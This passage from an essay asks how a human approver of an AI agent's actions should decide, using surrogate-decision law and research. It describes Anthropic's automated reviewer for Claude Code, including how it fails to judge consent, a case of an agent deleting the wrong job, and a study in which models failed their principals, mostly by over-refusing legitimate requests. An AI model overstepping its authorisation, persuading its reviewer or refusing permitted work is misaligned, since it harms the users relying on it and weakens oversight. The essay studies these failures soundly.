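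Parts of these notes are also relevant to someone approving an agent's actions. A decision-maker considers whether a person will regain capacity because the decision might wait until he can make it himself. The notes also say that consultation may be inappropriate for an everyday matter, such as whether to watch television, but is needed for a significant decision that isn't urgent. A series of minor decisions can become significant together. One $12 monthly subscription isn't worth a phone call, but a dozen are, because together they cost $1,728 a year.

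The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013). David James, who had been a professional musician for more than fifty years, went into hospital in May 2012, caught an infection there and became dependent on a ventilator. He later had a stroke and a cardiac arrest. By the autumn he lacked capacity to decide about treatment, though he still recognised his family, kissed his wife and seemed to enjoy watching videos on his son's phone. The hospital trust asked for a declaration that, if he got worse, it would be in his best interests for doctors to withhold drugs to support his circulation, treatment to replace his kidney function, and resuscitation. His medical team agreed unanimously, but his family thought that he would want to keep fighting, as he had fought cancer.

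An independent specialist initially reported that even Mr James's current treatment was inappropriate because he would never function as a musician again, but later withdrew that opinion. The individual version of best interests makes this mistake more likely, because people can easily take the most striking fact about someone's life and assume that nothing else in it would be enough for him.

The trial judge refused the declaration, giving great weight to Mr James's closeness to his family. The Court of Appeal granted it after his condition worsened sharply. One of its judges, Sir Alan Ward, held that Mr James's wishes had to give way to his medical interests. Lady Justice Arden thought that if his wishes were in doubt, the court should assume he would act as a reasonable person would. She thought a reasonable person would reject the treatments. Mr James died ten days after the hearing.

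The Supreme Court heard his widow's appeal because the principle mattered. Lady Hale, writing for all five judges, held that the trial judge had understood the law correctly, although the worsening of Mr James's condition justified the later declaration. Decision-makers must consider a patient's welfare in the widest sense, including its social and psychological sides, and must try to put themselves in his place. The test's purpose is "to consider matters from the patient's point of view", so they can't substitute what a reasonable patient would think for his own wishes and values. In her simplest example, it can't be in a patient's interests to give him food he dislikes when equally nutritious food is available. But Lady Hale also wrote that "we cannot always have what we want", and held that a patient's wishes need not prevail.

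Lady Hale's emphasis on the patient's point of view is in tension with the "objective test" in the official notes. The best way to reconcile them is probably that someone other than the patient makes the judgment, and no single factor decides it automatically, but that person must consider the patient's life as the patient sees it. The daughter must therefore treat her father's wish to see his classmates as one of the things that would make the trip good for him, not as a mistake to be weighed against his real interests.

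Johnson and Cerminara object that this mixture still lets a court overrule preferences it knows about. In *W v M* (2011), the Court of Protection refused to allow the withdrawal of artificial feeding from a woman in a minimally conscious state. Her family testified that she had often said she wouldn't want to live in complete dependence, but the judge thought she might value her present life. Johnson and Cerminara would use best interests only when nobody knows or can find out the patient's own views. *Aintree*, decided two years later, makes it harder but not impossible for a court to set aside evidence of those views.

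### Substituted interests

Daniel Sulmasy, a physician and ethicist, and Lois Snyder, of the American College of Physicians, proposed a different combination in 2010. Medical Ethics Advisor's *Surrogate model focuses on substituted interests* reports Sulmasy's complaint that doctors go straight to asking what the patient would have wanted, which relatives can't answer very well. Relatives know much more about what sort of person the patient is. They are unlikely to know whether he would want a particular dose of dopamine, but they can say whether he valued independence above everything or would put up with almost anything to be at a grandchild's wedding.

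Under the substituted interests model, the family therefore describes the patient and his values, and the doctor helps to work out his interests in this clinical situation. Together they reach the judgment that best represents him. The doctor makes a recommendation rather than leaving the family to choose alone. Sulmasy and Snyder point to evidence that families are less satisfied and more distressed when doctors delegate a decision to them than when doctors recommend one. An advance directive is a guide, and the patient can say in it whether surrogates should follow his preferences strictly or loosely.

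Sulmasy and Snyder's model differs from individual best interests mainly in what each person contributes to the decision. It also resembles Stout's mixed judgment standard, but Stout leaves the reasoning to the surrogate. Sulmasy and Snyder acknowledge that their model could bring back paternalism by doctors, and that researchers still need to find out whether it serves patients better.

The daughter could divide the work in a similar way. She knows what her father cares about, and the agent can find out whether $600 is a good fare and whether a refundable ticket exists. But she shouldn't rely on the agent as fully as a family relies on a doctor, who has professional duties to the patient and training that the family lacks. The agent made the proposal she is supposed to be checking, so she should judge for herself whether the trip would be good for her father. If she asks the agent and accepts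 its answer, her approval no longer provides an independent check.

### How American law ranks the standards

English law treats a person's wishes as part of his interests. American law usually puts his wishes first and turns to his interests only when his wishes aren't known. This ranking appears in two model laws by the Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers appointed by the states. A model law has no force until a state enacts it. Both model laws call the human representative an "agent", but "appointed representative" is clearer here.

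The Uniform Power of Attorney Act covers people who handle someone else's money and property. Section 114, in the version on the West Virginia Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* page, imposes three duties that the principal can't remove. The representative must follow the principal's reasonable expectations "to the extent actually known" and otherwise act in his best interest. She must also act in good faith and stay within the scope of the authority he granted. A general grant of authority isn't enough for high-risk transactions. *Why Your State Should Adopt the Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (Langan, 2023) gives the example of delegating the authority to someone else, which the principal must expressly permit.

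Whitton (2013), who was the act's reporter (the expert who works with the drafting committee), explains the order of these standards in *Understanding Duties and Conflicts of Interest*. The official comment puts substituted judgment first because it better protects a person's self-determination, and the principal doesn't have to write his expectations down. In her example, a man named Douglas appoints his wife, who shares his views on money and has made financial decisions with him for years. She will often know what he expects without any instructions. Their eldest son is next in line, but his parents have deliberately not told him what they give each child. If he takes over, he may have to use the best-interest standard almost at once, even though the document and the law are the same.

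The act also addresses conflicts of interest. If the daughter will inherit whatever her father doesn't spend, every refusal benefits her slightly. Under section 114, a representative who acts with care, competence and diligence for the principal's best interest isn't liable merely because she also benefits. This is sensible, since most representatives are relatives and most relatives have some stake in the outcome. But that stake also gives the daughter reason to be suspicious when she repeatedly concludes that spending less is best for her father.

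Section 17 of the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act (2023)* sets a similar ranking for medical decisions. The representative follows any direction in the patient's advance directive and his other goals, preferences and wishes, as far as she knows them or can reasonably find them out. If there is no direction and she can't learn his wishes, she decides in his best interest. Even then, his best interest is specific to him, because she must give primary consideration to what he is communicating now, including without words, and must consider his values as well as the risks and benefits. The official comment adds that loyalty means putting his wishes and interests ahead of her own.

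Few states have enacted the 2023 act so far. Delaware was the first, in September 2024, according to the Cape Gazette's *Five Things to Know About the New Law* (2025). Utah followed in 2025 with the Utah Legislature's *Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2025), which took effect in January 2026 and keeps the ranking intact. Oklahoma enacted its own version in May 2026, according to Medical Futility Blog's *Oklahoma Enacts Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2026). In 2026, Hawaii's legislators considered a bill to replace that state's older law.

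The effect of a ranking like this depends heavily on how much evidence counts as knowing someone's wishes. Johnson and Cerminara describe the case of Robert Wendland, who was minimally conscious after an accident and had repeatedly pulled out his feeding tube. Days before the accident, while discussing her father's slow death, he had told his wife, "Don't let that happen to me." A California judge strongly suspected that Wendland would have wanted to die but kept the tube in place because the evidence wasn't explicit enough. If courts demand a statement that matches the patient's exact condition, they will treat almost nobody's wishes as known and will usually decide by best interests, even though the statute ranks that standard second.

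### The reunion fare under both acts

Suppose the father signed a power of attorney before he left. Under the Power of Attorney Act, the daughter should first check what it authorizes her to do. If it set a $500 limit on travel, that limit would settle the question.

If the fare is within the approver's authority, she considers whether she knows what the principal expects. If he has told her on the phone, "If they fix a date, get me on anything under $700," she should approve the fare, even though she thinks the trip would do him no good. The instruction doesn't have to be in writing. If he has given no instruction and she is only 80 per cent sure that he would go, it is harder to say whether she knows what he expects. She could reasonably say that she does if her confidence comes from his having organised the reunion for forty years, but she is guessing if it comes from his having once said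 "might be fun".

If she is guessing what he would want, she turns to his best interest, including his health, his bank balance and what these friends mean to him. She may decide in good faith that the trip would be bad for him and refuse to approve it.

The Health-Care Decisions Act doesn't apply to the fare, though the daughter can still use the ranking. The Act covers only health care, and a representative's power to decide normally begins only when someone finds that the patient lacks capacity. According to the official comment to section 18, however, a patient with capacity can choose to defer to the representative's judgment, which is roughly what the father has done.

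She would start with any directions he left. If he had told her never to book anything non-refundable without asking him, she would have to ask him or refuse. If he left no direction, she would turn to his other wishes, including those she could reasonably find out. A text might be enough to learn whether he wants to go, so she should send one. If he is on a plane, she could ask the classmate organising the reunion whether he has said he is coming. She would decide by his best interest only if this failed, and would then give most weight to anything he has communicated lately, such as yesterday's complaint about his knees.

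The two acts differ little unless she has only a guess about what the father wants and could ask him. Under the health-care wording, she has to find out. Under the wording of the Power of Attorney Act, she could say that she doesn't actually know and decide by his best interest without texting him, which gives her own opinion more weight. Her duty of care would probably push her towards asking anyway, but the father could have changed that duty in the document. The health-care wording is clearly better for approvers, because a rule shouldn't give someone more discretion for asking less when the principal can answer.

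### The objection from paternalism

The main objection to deciding by the father's interests is that he has the capacity to decide for himself. Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for his own good. Andersson and Johansson quote the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who described the rights that protect against it as "expressive of one's sovereignty over oneself". English law also limits paternalism. Lady Hale observed that people with capacity can make decisions against their own interests, and no doubt often do. Under the Mental Capacity Act, an unwise decision alone doesn't show that someone lacks capacity. Some readers of the UN disability convention would go further and abandon the best-interests standard for adults altogether.

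The official notes to the act describe an exception for attorneys acting under a lasting power of attorney, which continues if the person who granted it loses capacity. These attorneys must follow the best interests principle even while that person still has capacity. So in England, the daughter could have a legal duty to consider her father's interests this week. But she would also have to involve him as far as practicable and consider his present wishes, so she would struggle to justify a refusal she had never mentioned to him.

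Refusing the fare for his own good wouldn't protect him. Suppose she is 80 per cent sure that he wants to go, and certain that he will have a miserable time if he does. If she approves, he pays $600, and there is an 80 per cent chance that he goes. If she refuses, he comes home on Sunday, and there is an 80 per cent chance that he buys the ticket himself for $900 and goes anyway. Refusing leaves his chance of a miserable weekend the same but raises his average spending from $600 to $720. Whether the trip is good for him would matter only if the higher price put him off, or if having a ticket made him feel that he had to go. To protect him reliably, she would have to stop him from choosing when he got home, which is much harder to defend than declining a request on her phone.

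Some people do ask for this kind of protection. If the father chose his daughter because he overspends and wants her to stop him, she respects his choice by refusing. Similarly, the optional form in the Delaware General Assembly's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act (2023)* (2024) has a line a patient can mark to let his representative be flexible with his instructions if she thinks that would be in his best interest. If he leaves it blank, she must follow his instructions even when she thinks something else would be better for him. That seems the right default for approvers too, since people can easily ask for this protection and would dislike discovering they had been given it without asking.

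Defenders of the best-interests view can reply that a $600 fare is a poor test, because the father can recover from losing $600. Suppose the agent instead proposes transferring $40,000 of his savings to an investment firm his daughter has never heard of, and he can't be reached until Sunday. If the firm is fraudulent, he may never get the money back. It would be strange for her to approve the transfer on the grounds that he has always been a gambler and would probably say yes.

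Suppose waiting would cost him a $50 fee and she puts the chance of fraud at 5 per cent. The expected loss from approving is $2,000, so she should wait even if she thinks the firm is probably honest. Waiting also interferes with him much less than refusing does, since he can still make the transfer on Sunday. The reunion fare is different because the price rises while she waits. If there is an 80 per cent chance that he wants to go, holding the request until the fare expires costs him $240 on average.

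Delaware's act makes a comparable exception for urgent and serious harm, although it concerns people whose capacity is in doubt. If a patient objects to a professional's finding that he lacks capacity, others must generally treat him as having it until a court or a second professional confirms the finding. They don't have to wait if he needs a prompt decision to avoid imminent death or serious harm to his health. So the law allows others to override his objection to prevent such harm, but not merely because they think they know better.

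Even a grave loss doesn't justify overruling a decision that a capable adult has plainly made. The father's doctors must accept his refusal of treatment even if he may die without it, so it would be odd if his daughter could overrule him about his savings. The seriousness of a loss is better treated as a reason to demand stronger evidence that the decision is his. Under the Oklahoma law, for example, others may not withhold food and fluids that a patient needs to stay alive unless he specifically directed it in his advance directive, so a relative's confident guess isn't enough. If the father told his daughter last week that he had looked into the firm and wanted to invest $40,000, she can argue with him or tell him that she won't be the one to approve it, but she has no right to block the transfer for his own good. If she has only the agent's proposal and her knowledge that he likes taking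 risks, she should hold the request until she has spoken to him.

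## The view that the approver should check only authority and harm

On a third view, the daughter checks only whether her father authorised this kind of action, whether the agent is doing what he asked for, and whether the result could irreparably harm him or anyone else. She doesn't need to judge whether he would go to the reunion, as substituted judgment requires, or whether going would do him good, as best interests requires. If the booking passes her checks, she approves it, even if she thinks reunions are a waste of money.

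A bank teller applies roughly this standard. Before handing over $600, she checks the customer's identity and balance, and she may stop a withdrawal that looks like fraud, but she doesn't ask whether the customer will spend the money on something worthwhile. A father who asks his daughter, "Can you approve things till Sunday?" may well want the same from her, just as someone who asks a neighbour to take in parcels doesn't expect her to send back any she considers extravagant.

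### What he would like and what he authorised

A father who enjoys comfort might be delighted to find himself in first class without having authorised the upgrade. The law on acting for other people depends on this difference. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from an influential summary of American case law, states that a representative has actual authority if, when she acts, she reasonably believes that the principal wants her to do this, and her belief accords with what he has conveyed to her. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* (2024), a text for law students, tells readers to look for both parts. The daughter's belief about first class may be reasonable, but it probably gives her no authority, because her father has never said or done anything to suggest that the agent should buy an upgrade.

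Authority extends beyond the literal words of a request to whatever is "necessary or incidental" to the principal's aims, as the representative reasonably understands them. In Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), someone who has to drive a package across the country may buy fuel at the principal's expense. Someone hired to buy first-edition gaming books may sign a purchase agreement for them, but not one that sends the buyer's unrelated claims over childhood bullying to arbitration instead of a court. The second example is based on a real case, in which a tax and estate-planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form. The court held that the lawyer had no authority to sign it.

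An AI agent buying a $600 fare could easily do something similar, such as accepting travel insurance or a membership that renews every year. The father asked for a plane ticket, and an approver who sees only the destination and the price can't tell that the agent has agreed to more.

The law doesn't support the strictest form of this view, on which the father's preferences are irrelevant once he has given permission. A representative who knows what the principal meant by an instruction must follow that meaning. Otherwise, she must interpret it as a reasonable person in her position would, given the circumstances and her duty of loyalty. Her authority also ends if circumstances change so much that she should realise the principal would no longer agree. So the daughter can use what she knows about her father to interpret a permission he gave, but not to invent one, and her own preferences are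 irrelevant.

She also has to consider her own authority because she, like the agent, is acting for her father. Under the American Law Institute's rules, as with a power of attorney, she can't hand her phone to her husband to approve actions for the weekend unless she has authority to delegate. If her father permanently lost the capacity to make these decisions, his casual request would stop giving her authority once she knew. He would need a written document to keep her authority in force after that.

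The daughter can't settle any of this from the request on her phone. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current technical protocols can establish that the software permitted an agent to act, but not under whose legal authority it acted or whether that person validly granted that authority. The father may have connected his credit card to the agent months ago to pay for groceries. The agent can now charge a flight to the card, but the daughter can't tell from that whether he wanted the agent to do so.

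### An automated reviewer that makes the same check

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes software that does almost exactly what the daughter should do under this view. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs computer programs. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user and allows or blocks each one.

The reviewer has more than twenty default rules about harm, covering irreversible loss, sending private data to outsiders, and interfering with things other people share. It also has to decide whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action relates to the user's goal. A request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them. In a case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and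 the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. A household agent could make the same mistake with "cancel my gym membership" if the father and his wife belong to different gyms.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanation of why the action is fine. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. For the same reason, the daughter would be wise to read her father's request before she reads the agent's case for the fare. Anthropic also tried a reviewer that saw only the actions. It missed fewer dangerous actions than any other version, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. An approver who can't see her principal's own words will have the same trouble.

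The finished reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It did much worse on a small sample of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, letting through 17 per cent, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged consent. It found apparent permission, such as approval of a similar earlier action, and didn't check whether that permission covered the new one. The daughter could easily make the same mistake by reasoning that her father let the agent book a flight in March.

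### Applying the check to the reunion fare

If the father told the agent, "Book me a seat to the reunion, up to $700," then he authorised the $600 fare, and the agent is buying what he asked for. He can also recover from losing $600, so his daughter should approve the purchase without considering whether he will enjoy himself.

It is just as clear that she should refuse or ask him if he told the agent only to watch fares, since that doesn't include buying a ticket, or if the agent found the invitation in his inbox and looked for flights unprompted. This holds even if she thinks he would probably go. A $500 limit also rules out the fare, as it would under the Power of Attorney Act's rule on scope.

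"Sort out my travel to the reunion" is harder to interpret. It surely covers buying a ticket, but it may not cover a non-refundable one. If he has bought the cheapest seat on every trip for twenty years, she can reasonably read the instruction as allowing a non-refundable ticket. If a refundable seat costs only $20 more, she has reason to doubt that the agent is doing what he meant.

The harm check needs a more precise threshold than "beyond repair." Non-refundable fares and haircuts are irreversible, and an approver who refused everything irreversible would block much of what the user uses the agent for. It makes more sense to consider both whether the user could undo the result and how badly it would affect him if he couldn't. The $40,000 transfer to an unknown firm fails that test, and so does deleting his only copies of the family photographs, although that costs nothing. Forwarding his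 classmates' addresses to a marketing company could do lasting harm to them, even if he would never notice.

Now suppose he gave the agent clear permission, and the organisers then turn the weekend into a tribute to a business partner who once cheated him. The fare is still within his instruction and won't ruin him, so a mechanical check would let it through. But his daughter knows that he would hate to go and that he hasn't heard the news. Under the legal rule on changed circumstances, which gives a better answer, she should realise he would no longer agree and treat his permission as having ended. His permission still stands if he will hate the weekend only because the food is bad and everyone talks about their surgery, since he knew that when he asked for the ticket.

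The opposite case is an action he would welcome but hasn't authorised. Suppose he set a $500 limit, she can't reach him, and she is 80 per cent sure he would want the $600 fare anyway. By the earlier calculation, keeping to his limit costs him $120 more on average than approving the fare. In return, the limit still protects him when she is confident but mistaken, which it couldn't do if she ignored it whenever she felt sure enough.

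A rule this strict would sometimes be absurd. Suppose a pipe bursts while he is away, and the agent finds a plumber who charges $520, which is $20 over the limit. Hardly anyone would want their approver to let the kitchen flood to save $20. The approver should check the harm of refusing as well as the harm of the action, and approve going over a limit if keeping to it would cause serious damage that the principal plainly wouldn't accept. Missing the cheap fare costs him $300, which isn't damage of that kind.

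### An approver with two loyalties

A shop clerk who approves refunds is well suited to checking only authority and harm. Her authority comes from her employer, whose money she is refunding, and her opinion of the customer shouldn't affect her decision. If the policy allows refunds within 30 days and a customer returns a lamp on day 12, she should approve the refund even if she finds him rude.

But the clerk is handling the customer's request as well as her employer's money, and the two can conflict. Suppose the policy entitles him to $80 in cash, and the agent proposes $50 in store credit because that is all he asked for. An approver who checks only that the proposal fits the policy and his request will approve it. Under the American Law Institute's rules, someone who truly represented both sides would have to deal fairly and in good faith with each and tell each that she was also acting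 for the other. She would also have to disclose any other fact that she knew, or should know, would reasonably affect their decisions, unless they already knew it or didn't want to know it. The $80 is clearly such a fact. A clerk normally represents only the shop, so these duties don't bind her. But when a company advertises an agent as working for the customer, it is much less obvious to him that the clerk represents only the shop, and it would be better for her to send the proposal back with a note about the cash.

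The developer's settings can also determine whose decision is final. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that an organisation can add rules to Claude Code that block an action even if one of its own users asks for it. That is reasonable when an employee is working on the company's systems. It would be a poor model for a family account, where the daughter may be the administrator only because she is better with computers, and the money still belongs to her father.

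AI agents can lose track of whom they represent. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 AI models on conversations in which the model acts for one person while dealing with another, such as selling a car for someone who won't go below $12,000 and doesn't want the buyer to know. Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that handle phone disputes for customers. Nine models failed their principal in at most about a fifth of cases, and one did somewhat worse. The other three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing the principal's legitimate requests. The fixes Li and Shi tried reduced either leaks or excessive refusals but made the other worse. An approver can fail in the same way. A clerk who rejects every doubtful refund protects her employer's money but may break its promise to honour its refund policy.

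Relatives often have a personal stake in the money. The American Law Institute's rules require a representative to act loyally for the principal's benefit. She may not use his property or confidential information for her own purposes, or deal with him on behalf of someone whose interests are opposed to his. He can consent to an exception if she acts in good faith, deals fairly with him and tells him the important facts. His consent must cover either a specific transaction or a type of transaction that both could expect in the ordinary course of her work for him.

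"Approve things till Sunday" isn't that kind of consent. If the agent proposes paying $2,000 to the daughter's own decorating business, she should leave the decision to her father, even if the invoice is fair and he would happily pay it.

Refusals are harder to police, because a daughter who stands to inherit can gain from them without any payment to her appearing in the accounts. The authority-and-harm view has an advantage here over the best-interests view, which lets her refuse for reasons her father could hardly disprove. Under the narrower check, she has to point to a limit he set, a mismatch with his request or a serious harm, and he can dispute any of these when he gets home.

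The agent may also mistake her opinions for her father's. Chen and colleagues note that standard chat formats put all human input under a single "user" role. If she rejects the fare with the message "he'd rather stay at home", the agent may take this as coming from him and stop looking for flights. A safer message would be "I can't approve this without asking him".

### Whom older people expect the agent to serve

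Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied whom an agent should work for as an older person's mind declines. They showed storyboards of possible conflicts to 18 healthy older adults and 10 people in the early stages of cognitive decline, who took part together with their caregivers. In one storyboard, a woman's agent goes with her to an appointment, and her son later asks the agent about it. Participants expected the agent to work for the older person at first and then gradually more for the caregivers. Healthy participants wanted it to decide as they themselves would, while those in decline preferred it to decide as their caregivers would, partly because they worried about being a burden.

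This seems to support giving the daughter's judgment more weight as her father gets worse, although the participants were reacting to imagined situations, and what people generally expect isn't the same as what this father has authorised. Her authority also doesn't grow automatically as he declines. If he wants her judgment to count for more once he can no longer manage his bills, he can say so now and describe what should trigger the change. She can't assume that he will want an agent early enough to give these instructions, since the healthy older adults in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025) resisted adopting one before the first signs of decline.

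He may not want his daughter to be the approver at all. For *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2025), Lee, Deshields and colleagues interviewed ten older adults on low incomes who reported cognitive decline and, for each, someone who helped them. Many of the older adults hid signs of vulnerability from their adult children while telling neighbours and friends about the same needs. An 86-year-old woman relied on neighbours to help her dress each morning and left her front door unlocked for them, but worked hard to keep this from her son. Another older adult left cheques, cash and a note of personal details by the door for the neighbours who ran errands to the bank.

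Only one of the ten helpers was an adult child, so the study is better evidence of why older people keep things from their children than of how well the children would do the job. But an approval request can reveal what the parent has been hiding. If an agent asks a son to approve a payment to a home-care company, he learns that his mother needs home care. An approver who checks only authority and harm needs much less information than one who has to reconstruct the principal's values. She has no reason, for example, to read the principal's messages to find out how he feels about his classmates. No approver should pass on what she learns to other relatives, such as her brother.

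### Whether people can do this narrower job

People are surprisingly bad at checking authority and harm, even though it looks easier than predicting what someone else would choose. In a test of human approval in Claude Code, published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. Partway through each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Nothing dangerous could run, whatever the tester answered.

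Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers refused six that the reviewer would have allowed, so using both would have blocked 943. An approver who saw only the few requests that software couldn't settle might be more alert, but Anthropic didn't test that.

Fatigue explains part of the result. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. A daughter who gets four requests a week won't tire like that. But even the fresh testers missed about five dangerous commands in six, so fewer prompts alone won't make her reliable.

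In everyday use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. This alone proves little, because most of the requests are probably harmless. It is more telling that the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans come up less often and are easier to understand than a line of code, which may explain some of the gap. Users reading a plan can also consider whether they want the work done that way, and they are likely to have opinions about it. An approver acting for someone else should put such opinions aside, so she is left with the kind of request that people seem to review least carefully.

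Anthropic sells Claude Code and used these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had a reason to want the reviewer to do better. Some of its other evidence is weaker than the experiment. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work. The gap in the controlled experiment is too large to be explained by such differences.

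The testers were approving actions in their own sessions, so nobody knows how well they would have done on someone else's behalf. The daughter might be more careful with her father's money than with her own, or less careful because she won't bear the loss. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, because they worked in an environment built for the study. That makes them a little like the daughter, although she has to answer to her father.

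The people in the experiment knew what they had asked the agent to do, while the daughter may know only what appears on her phone. But a $600 flight is much easier to understand than a shell command, and a person with no technical training can see that $40,000 is a lot of money. The experiment also tested whether people notice danger, not whether they notice that an action goes beyond a request. Anthropic's automated reviewer had the most trouble judging authority, and a relative who remembers what the father said might be better at it. This would be worth testing, because if relatives are better, that would be a reason to have software check for harm and let the daughter decide whether her father asked for the action.

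There is some evidence that people care whether an action fits the request. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Two-thirds said they were less likely to approve a request that didn't match the task, and nearly as many said they looked more closely at unexpected ones. Just under half believed they read permission requests carefully, while a fifth said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, which probably make the respondents seem more careful than they are. *Let the Agent Do It?* also mentions an experiment by Yan in which people explicitly approved most of the agent's overreaching actions.

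About 31 per cent of the practitioners said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. This may mean that people take better care of things that belong to someone else, or just that they could lose their jobs over a mistake at work.

Even attentive approvers won't agree on what is harmful. Almost a quarter of those practitioners would never let an agent delete files, whereas others would allow it with enough care. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), three AI models told to play different reviewers judged 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately borderline. The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. Overall agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but some of the disagreement came from the models' instructions. The survey is better evidence about people, even though it measured what they said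 rather than what they did.

This disagreement makes the narrower check less likely to keep the approver's tastes out of the decision. A daughter who hates financial risk can apply the check honestly and still find serious harm in purchases that her brother would approve, because her own preferences affect what she counts as serious. She can partly correct for this by using her father's threshold where she knows it. If he has told her that losing $1,000 wouldn't trouble him, she shouldn't refuse a $600 fare as too harmful, even if losing $200 would keep her awake.

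## How well people predict others' wishes, and what they apply instead

The daughter can apply her father's idea of a serious loss only if she knows what it is, and she needs to know more to judge what he would probably choose or what is in his interests. She probably believes she knows him well enough. Medical researchers have tested for decades whether patients' relatives are right to believe the same.

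### How often relatives are right

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports a review of 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. The studies put 151 imagined situations to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. In one situation, the patient imagines that she has been in a coma for months after a stroke, needs a machine to breathe and will probably not wake up. She says whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops, and the surrogate separately predicts her answer. Across the studies, surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for a coin toss.

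Surrogates predicted equally well whether the patient had chosen them or the law had assigned them as next of kin. Those who had talked to the patient about treatment did no better than those who hadn't, and in several studies doctors did worse than relatives. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that accuracy is below 68 per cent in real hospitals, where surrogates are under great stress and may struggle with the medical facts.

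A later review found similar accuracy but somewhat better evidence that talking with the patient helps. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed 34 articles, 26 of which examined surrogates' predictions. The median accuracy was 71 per cent. In two studies led by Sulmasy, surrogates did better if the patient had discussed end-of-life care with them, and in the larger study, of 300 pairs, a detailed conversation was associated with nearly twice the odds of a correct prediction. But Moorman's 2008 study of 2,750 pairs found that conversations made surrogates less likely to be unsure, but no less likely to be wrong.

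Families who talk about death probably differ from other families in many ways, so studies in which researchers arrange the help are more informative. Clayton and colleagues include two small ones. In one, with 60 pairs, surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss his values with a researcher. In the other, with only 14 pairs, every surrogate who watched a video of someone with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. The video showed the condition they were asked about but gave no information about their own relative.

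People also overrate how well they know each other. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) studied 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over whose partners took part in the same survey. More than 80 per cent said they knew their partner's end-of-life wishes "rather" or "very" well. On 11 questions, such as how important it was to the partner not to die alone, respondents gave their partner's exact answer to 5.1 on average. The average rises to 8.6 if "important" and "very important" are counted as the same answer and the two negative answers are also combined. More confident respondents were only slightly more accurate. Those who said they knew their partner's wishes very well gave, on average, about two-thirds of an exact answer more than those who said they didn't.

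Stout's mixed judgment standard and Sulmasy and Snyder's substituted interests model both assume that relatives know a person's values better than they know what he would decide. Whitlatch's study of 267 pairs, also in the dementia review, partly supports this. Surrogates generally knew which values mattered to a relative with cognitive impairment, but they underestimated the importance of 16 of the 24 values. Such an error would be serious in the reunion case, where the daughter's answer depends on how much her father's friends matter to him compared with his money.

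### What 96 per cent agreement can hide

These percentages can also overstate how well surrogates predict patients' wishes. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, interviewed 200 patients who had come to a Michigan emergency department for reasons other than a stroke, along with the surrogate each patient named. Patients and surrogates heard the same four scenarios about a sudden stroke.

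The first scenario offered a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. In 191 pairs, both the patient and the surrogate wanted the drug. In four pairs only the patient wanted it, in another four only the surrogate did, and in one pair both refused. So 192 of the 200 pairs (96 per cent) agreed.

But 195 patients and 195 surrogates said yes, so most pairs would have agreed even if the researchers had matched them at random. Two randomly chosen people would both say yes with probability 0.975 × 0.975, or 0.9506, and both say no with probability 0.025 × 0.025, or 0.0006. That makes 0.951 in all. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, divides the agreement above this level by the most there could have been:

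κ = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

An agreement score of 0.18 is low, since 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused the drug. A surrogate who knew nothing about the patient and always said yes would have been right 195 times, three more than the real surrogates. A single fixed answer would also have beaten the surrogates in each of the other scenarios.

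| Choice offered | Pairs that agreed | Match if every surrogate gave the patients' majority answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| Drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| Drug or an ordinary research trial | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
| Drug or a trial that shifts patients towards the better treatment | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

This comparison is a little unfair to the surrogates, since nobody told them what most patients wanted. They also heard the scenarios in the same words as the patients, so some may have given their own preferences instead of predicting the patient's. Even so, they were fairly sure that the patient had chosen the same, rating their certainty between 7.5 and 8.4 out of 10.

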